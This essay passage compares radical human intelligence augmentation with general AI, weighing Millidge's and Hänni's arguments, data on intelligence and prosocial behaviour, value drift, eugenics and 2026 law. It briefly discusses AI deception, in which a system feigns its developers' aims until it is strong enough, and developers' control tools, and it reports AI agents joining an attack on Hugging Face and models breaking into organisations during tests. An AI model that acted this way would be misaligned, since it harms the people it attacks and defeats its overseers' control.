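Beren Millidge, who finds biological enhancement more frightening than AI, doubts that people could have radical augmentation without AI for long. To redesign human brains, scientists would need to understand how brains produce intelligence, and engineers might be able to use the same knowledge to build intelligent machines. There may be only a narrow range in which scientists know enough neuroscience for radical augmentation but not enough for general AI.

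Genetic selection mostly avoids the risk that research on enhancing intelligence will also help people build general AI. A polygenic score links genetic variants to test results without explaining how the brain uses them, so clinics could raise intelligence and learn little about how it works. Brain emulation, and implants that do part of the thinking, are much harder to separate from AI research. This overlap would matter most under a ban that relied on counting chips. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so engineers who learned how it works might be able to build general AI without a large data centre for inspectors to find.

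## Whether enhanced humans would be safer than AI

A ban on AI would not remove the risks from augmented humans. If strong augmentation worked, a small group could outthink everyone else, who would come to depend on the group's decisions. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that superhuman minds built like human brains would solve the problems of aligning and controlling AI "by avoiding them entirely". But in November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that augmented humans would be harder to make safe than AI. Hänni replied in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*.

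### Control over an AI and over a child

Millidge starts from the familiar facts that people want power, status and pleasure, and that some lie, betray their friends and stage coups. Power also tends to corrupt people who seemed decent before they had it. AI researchers worry that a system might pretend to share its developers' aims until it is strong enough to stop, and humans are capable of the same deception.

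He then compares developers' control over an AI with the control that anyone has over a person.

| | AI | Augmented person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading thoughts | Developers can read its written reasoning and decode some of its internal activity without disturbing it | Brain scans pick up a few simple words, images and decisions, and the person notices the scanner |
| Undoing mistakes | Developers can pause it, retrain it or go back to an earlier version | Nobody can restore a brain to an earlier state |
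| Experiments | Developers can train many versions and compare them | Each takes about 20 years and may be unethical |
| Upbringing | Developers choose the training data | Parents control only part of what a child learns, and children often reject it |
| Repeating a success | Exact copies | Even clones would develop differently |

Millidge asks what anyone could do if a tenth of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths. Few people would accept executing them or locking them up for life before they had committed a crime. He concludes that if people can't align an AI even with all these tools, they have no hope of aligning augmented humans without them.

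This follows only if control is what makes a powerful mind safe. Most children grow up to be reasonably decent, though their parents have none of the tools in the table. Those tools help developers correct a bad mind, but they don't show how often one would arise.

Developers also have to use them in time. According to METR, in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents were probably responsible. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

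### Similar minds

Hänni assumes that a mind's values depend on how it is built, and that a modest change in the mind changes its values only modestly. People who grow up in today's societies have fairly good values, so somewhat modified people in somewhat modified societies should too. He compares human values to an arrow that landed first and had the target drawn around it afterwards. The best way to hit that target again is to shoot a similar arrow in a similar way, and general AI would be a very different arrow.

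The word "somewhat" is the weak point in this argument, because a child with 5 extra IQ points would obviously be similar to people today, but nobody knows whether a person 7 standard deviations above the mean would be. Millidge also doubts that good values come from human biology. He thinks the morals people most want to pass on are largely cultural, spread through language, and often restrain natural impulses. Language models learn from the same language and already understand ordinary morality well. But it is possible to understand what people value without caring about it, as successful fraudsters do.

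The research organisation Forethought goes further than Millidge and argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, partly because AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people. It wants AIs to consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. Developers would need to be confident that an AI was reflecting honestly, which is the part of alignment that pessimists think nobody can check.

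Human values have also changed over time. Most people of a few centuries ago would find today's morals shocking, and Millidge expects the values of augmented humans to drift just as far. Hänni argues that if people reflect carefully and endorse each step, the values they reach may be the right ones, even if they are surprising. Millidge objects that one could equally declare that whatever an AI came to value was correct. They disagree about whether a change in values is safer when humans reason their way to it, and no experiment could settle that.

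### Shared needs and scattered power

Hänni's social arguments are stronger because they don't depend on a theory of values. Augmented people would grow up in many families and countries, and no company would own them. They would need the same air, food and temperatures as everyone else, so they would have little reason to make Earth uninhabitable. A law that stopped swindlers from cheating a genius's unaugmented parents out of their house would also protect other unaugmented people, such as the Amish. Each augmented person would take years to raise and would need food, so ordinary workers could compete with them for jobs for much longer than they could with cheap copies of an AI. Governments would also have time to react, because augmented people would work at human speed.

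Even Millidge grants that the delay would help, since everybody would have 10 to 20 years' warning before the first augmented children had much influence.

But these advantages are greatest if augmentation spreads widely and slowly, whereas replacing general AI requires large gains soon. A programme that quickly raised several hundred thousand future researchers would look less like ordinary family life. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that society would be bad at regulating people unlike any it has dealt with. Ordinary people might not understand what the augmented were doing, notice when they were lying or offer them suitable work and friends. Ordinary workers would also lose much of their protection if robots made material goods plentiful, because the augmented would no longer need their labour.

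A commenter under Hänni's note would accept a group of augmented people even if 1 per cent of them were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them. Suppose each of a million augmented people has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. About 10,000 would be dangerous, and 990,000 equally able people could restrain them. If a company instead runs a million copies of one AI that has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, there is a 99 per cent chance that every copy is safe and a 1 per cent chance that every copy is dangerous. The average number of dangerous minds is the same in both cases, but only in the AI case might there be nobody of equal ability to restrain them.

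The comparison reverses if one person can cause a catastrophe alone, for example with an engineered virus. If just one augmented person in 100,000 wanted to do this, a population of a million would include about ten such people. Building such a weapon today generally takes a skilled team, whose members might refuse to help or reveal the plan, but a much more capable person would need less help.

### Are cleverer people kinder?

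The largest study of this question comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men once took an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service. Elinder and Erixson (2023), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, matched the scores of 1.2 million people with official records from later in life. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), people were 40 per cent more likely to give to charity, 31 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car for each extra standard deviation of intelligence.

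Clever people may simply have had generous parents, so the two economists also compared twins within 5,890 pairs. In the study's 2023 version, the differences between twins were 26 per cent for charity, 11 per cent for voting and 13 per cent for cars. Family background and shared genes therefore seem to explain more than half of the link with voting, but much less of the link with charity. Elinder and Erixson (2025) report that people with higher scores also tended to do better on a survey measure of altruism.

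This is mildly good news for supporters of augmentation, but the good deeds took little effort or money. A single gift of 200 kronor, about $20, counted as giving to charity, and voting meant turning out for one European election. Such acts don't show how people treat others when they have great power over them. The test's top band also covered every IQ above 126, so the study can't distinguish people at 130 from people at 160.

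Experiments in which volunteers share out money are less encouraging. Elinder and Erixson list some in which cleverer players gave less, some in which they gave more and some that found no difference. Cleverer people seem to cooperate more when they meet the same partner repeatedly. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites an analysis in which the cooperation rate was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every extra 100 points in a college's average SAT score. But repeated cooperation is usually in a player's own interest, and clever players may just see this sooner. Augmented people who no longer needed anyone else would have less to gain from cooperating.

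Highly intelligent people can be cruel. When psychologists tested the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, their average IQ was about 128. Their intelligence didn't prevent their cruelty, but this doesn't mean it made them worse, since people who reach the top of any government tend to be intelligent.

The safety of genetic methods depends on how the variants that raise intelligence affect character. *Learning to give* (2026) found that a polygenic score for education, which overlaps with intelligence, explained about 2 per cent of the variance in blood donation, charitable giving and volunteering, and had no clear association with informal help. Much of the link disappeared when the researchers took account of how long people had spent in education. Other studies have found that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of ADHD and schizophrenia. Geneticists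 know much less about any link with callousness or the love of power, which matter more for safety.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists "more capable but not wiser" among the dangers of augmentation. Benson-Tilsen gives the analogy of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be disastrous.

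### Value drift under repeated selection

Value drift is a change in what someone cares about as a by-product of some other change. Selection for intelligence could cause it because many genetic variants affect several traits. Geneticists measure the genetic overlap between two traits with a genetic correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. If genes matter equally for both traits, raising intelligence by 7 SDs moves the other trait by an average of 7 × *r* SDs.

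The table applies this to callousness. The last two columns show what share of augmented people would be callous enough to rank among today's most callous 1 per cent, depending on whether callousness rose or fell.

| Size of the genetic correlation | Average change in callousness | Share if callousness rises with intelligence | Share if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 SDs | 2.4% | 0.4% |
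| 0.1 | 0.7 SDs | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 SDs | 18% | 0.01% |

So a correlation too weak to notice in daily life could make augmented people much more or much less dangerous. The Swedish results suggest that less dangerous is more likely. The correlation hardly matters for present-day embryo selection, since a gain of 5 IQ points and a correlation of 0.2 in the bad direction would raise the share only from 1 to 1.2 per cent.

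Repeated selection in the laboratory is risky because nobody grows up between rounds, so a change in character would first show years after the last round. Adding 7 SDs might take at least 19 rounds. If parents waited for each generation to grow up, they could see how the children had turned out and change course, but 19 generations would take nearly 500 years. Hänni's argument that slow change is safe therefore doesn't cover the fastest genetic methods.

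Values could also drift because each generation would choose the traits of the next. Ambitious parents might prefer slightly more ambitious children, who might prefer even more ambition in theirs. A shift of 0.2 SDs per generation adds up to 1 SD after five generations if every shift is in the same direction, but typically to less than half that if the direction is random.

Poultry breeding shows that selection can have social side effects. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir chose breeding hens by how many eggs their whole cage laid, rather than how many each hen laid. Within a few generations, annual mortality in the cages fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent, largely because the hens stopped attacking one another. Selecting for IQ, like selecting the best individual layers, rewards individual performance. But the parallel is imperfect, because a hen may lay more eggs by bullying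 her neighbours, and hurting others does not improve a person's IQ score.

The obvious remedy is to select for kindness as well. A commenter on *New cause area* suggests offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement, but admits that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. In the discussion of Hänni's note, a supporter of genetic enhancement is more nervous about choosing personality than about raising IQ. Personality is harder to measure, and parents or governments might choose obedience. A commenter on *Genomic emancipation* imagines a dictatorship or cult raising children who are easy to brainwash, and would rather ban research on the genetics of personality. Selecting for values gives great power to whoever chooses them, though values are left to drift without it.

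### Where the reversal test fails

In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, in which opponents of higher intelligence must say why the present level should be the best one. They also devised a stronger version, the double reversal test.

In one thought experiment, a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Doctors offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the loss, and people accept. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before the accident. Should the authorities add more of it to prevent this? Anyone who says no has accepted a rise in intelligence, and can't object to the same rise merely because it is a change.

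A person can pass the simple test by giving a good reason to keep the present level. For example, raising or lowering everyone's height by 30 centimetres would be a nuisance because houses, cars and beds fit people as they are. *HIA and X-risk part 2* similarly argues that laws and institutions have adapted to people of roughly present intelligence and might fail to restrain much more intelligent people. Such reasons are weaker if the change is slow enough for institutions to adapt.

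The story of the polluted water also leaves out the hardest problems, because its therapy is safe, gives a small gain and reaches everybody. Strong augmentation would give a huge gain to a few people by a method with unknown side effects. It also matters who becomes more intelligent, since people can consistently welcome cleverer doctors and not want cleverer dictators.

### Eugenics and consent

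Francis Galton coined the word *eugenics* in 1883 for improving humanity through breeding. American states later sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled feeble-minded, sometimes based on an intelligence test. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and later murdered disabled patients. One commenter on *New cause area* thinks that reopening the subject drives people away from the Effective Altruism movement, because many racial groups associate it with oppression and genocide.

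Benson-Tilsen replies that the difference is who decides. He opposes paying particular kinds of people to have children or not to have them, and he usually avoids the word "enhancement" because it suggests a single standard of what is better. *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents be free to choose their children's genomes, with some exceptions, and that the law protect this choice from the state.

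Parental choice removes force, the worst feature of the old eugenics. But another commenter on *New cause area* points out that supporters of the technology won't control how others use it once it exists, and that a dictatorship need not respect anyone's liberty. Proposing augmented children as a replacement for AI is also in tension with the principle of parental choice, because it treats them as the means by which society would cure ageing and make goods plentiful. If too few parents wanted geniuses, a government that had given up AI in the expectation of these benefits would be tempted to pay or pressure parents to have them.

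Children can't consent to genetic enhancement before they are born. The usual reply is that no child consents to its genes, whether they come from chance or choice. It is also hard to say that embryo selection leaves the chosen child worse off, because a different choice would have led to a different child. Editing, however, changes an embryo that might otherwise have become a healthy person, so the edited person could have a real complaint.

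Neither reply justifies large risks for other people's benefit. Rules on medical research generally let children take part only if the risk is very small or they may benefit themselves, and families can withdraw them. A person with 350 edits could never withdraw, and might pass the consequences on to her own children.

### A genetic upper class

Rich parents would probably get augmentation first. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, warns of "genetic haves and have-nots" in its *Human Gene Editing Frequently Asked Questions*. It adds that enhanced children would probably also benefit from money and good schools, whether or not their genes made them better at anything.

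In the discussion of Hänni's note, a defender of genetic enhancement guesses that a strong version could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000, and wants governments to subsidise it with vouchers that parents could spend on any genetic choice. The defender also expects enhanced and ordinary people to form an overlapping continuum instead of two classes, because uptake would be slow, parents would want different things, and the genes that clinics can use account for only part of a child's intelligence.

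The overlap in intelligence between augmented and ordinary people depends on augmentation being weak. If augmented people had an average IQ of 205 and their scores varied as much as everyone else's, only about one in 740 would score below 160, a score that only about one ordinary person in 30,000 exceeds. Cheap and equal access could prevent a class divide among the children of one generation, but not a divide between them and older people, who were born too early for embryo enhancement.

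Different groups might also take up the technology at different rates. A commenter on *New cause area* imagines Bulgarians embracing it and Romanians banning it, and expects the Bulgarians to treat Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen replies that augmented children would vary too much, and grow up in too many places, to form a distinct group. But polygenic scores work better for people of European descent, so existing racial inequalities could grow even if every country allowed the technology. Augmented people could also face discrimination, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that persecution might make them selfish or reckless.

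The children would also have to live with their parents' expectations. Parents who had paid for a genius might be disappointed by a child who wanted to be a gardener. Supporters rightly reply that ambitious parents already push their children with tutors and private schools, but genetic selection adds a predicted score that a child may hear about for years and still fail to live up to. Benson-Tilsen worries about parents who would enlist their children in a cause, but his own movement also expects a lot of these children, since it hopes that many will grow up to save the world.

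### Law and public opinion in 2026

Most countries with a policy on heritable editing forbid it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* reports formal bans in more than 40 countries. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 96 countries. They found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering any trial of heritable editing.

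The rules on embryo selection are looser. American clinics can offer it for intelligence. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions, but some patients have sent their embryos' genetic data to an American company, which ranked the embryos.

Scientists have so far mostly opposed heritable editing on safety grounds. After He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, the organisers of an international summit called his report "deeply disturbing" and judged the risks too great for clinical trials "at this time", according to *After the Storm* (2019). In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. The start-up Preventive still raised about $30 million that year for research on embryo editing, from backers including Sam Altman. The company says it aims to prevent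 disease.

A moratorium until 2035 would delay editing but would not affect embryo selection. It could lead to a permanent rule that allowed editing against disease and forbade it for intelligence. That distinction would be hard to make. The US National Academies point out that people differ so much on every trait that there is little basis for calling any one condition normal.

Most Americans still seem to want a line drawn between treating disease and raising intelligence. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72 per cent approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth, but only 19 per cent approved of doing so to make the baby more intelligent. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen roughly summarises public opinion as 45 per cent for and 55 against when the aim is to prevent disease, and 30 for and 70 against when it is to raise intelligence.

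People are more willing to use the technology than to approve of it. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans whether they would use a free service to improve a child's chance of getting into a top college. About 38 per cent said they were more likely than not to use embryo screening, and 28 per cent gene editing. Even if only 1 per cent of American births involved strong augmentation, about 360,000 augmented children would be born in ten years, which might be enough to produce 100,000 publishing researchers.

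### An oppressive elite or no humanity

Hänni says augmented humans might build a vast dome for themselves and make the rest of the planet uninhabitable, killing every other human. He calls this very bad, but thinks it matters a great deal that the future would still be human. One possible reason, given by a commenter on *New cause area*, is that augmented humans would certainly be conscious, whereas AI might replace people with machines that experience nothing.

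For the people who died, a massacre by augmented humans would be no better than a massacre by AI, so the person-affecting view treats the two as equally bad. On the impersonal view, the human survivors count for a lot, because their descendants could live well for a very long time. Oppression without massacre is harder to rank. Most people would prefer a harsh government to extinction, but some forms of slavery might be worse than death, especially if they never ended.

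Oppressive elites have not lasted forever, because they needed other people to work and fight for them, they quarrelled among themselves, and their leaders died. Stalin, Mao and Franco all held power until death, and their countries changed course within a few years. If augmented people achieved the goals of this project, robots could replace workers and soldiers, and a cure for ageing could keep a dictator in power for centuries. The quarrels would probably remain, which is a good reason to want augmented people spread among many countries.

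General AI could also produce an oppressive elite. A government or company with an obedient AI could use many copies of it as officials and police, without needing anyone's cooperation. AI therefore carries risks of both oppression and extinction, while augmented people would mainly pose a risk of oppression, unless one of them built a weapon that killed everybody or they went on to build AI. The comparison also depends on how likely each outcome is. If extinction were ten times as bad as permanent oppression, and AI never produced an oppressive elite, AI would be safer as long as its chance of causing extinction was less than a tenth of the chance that augmented people would become permanent oppressors.
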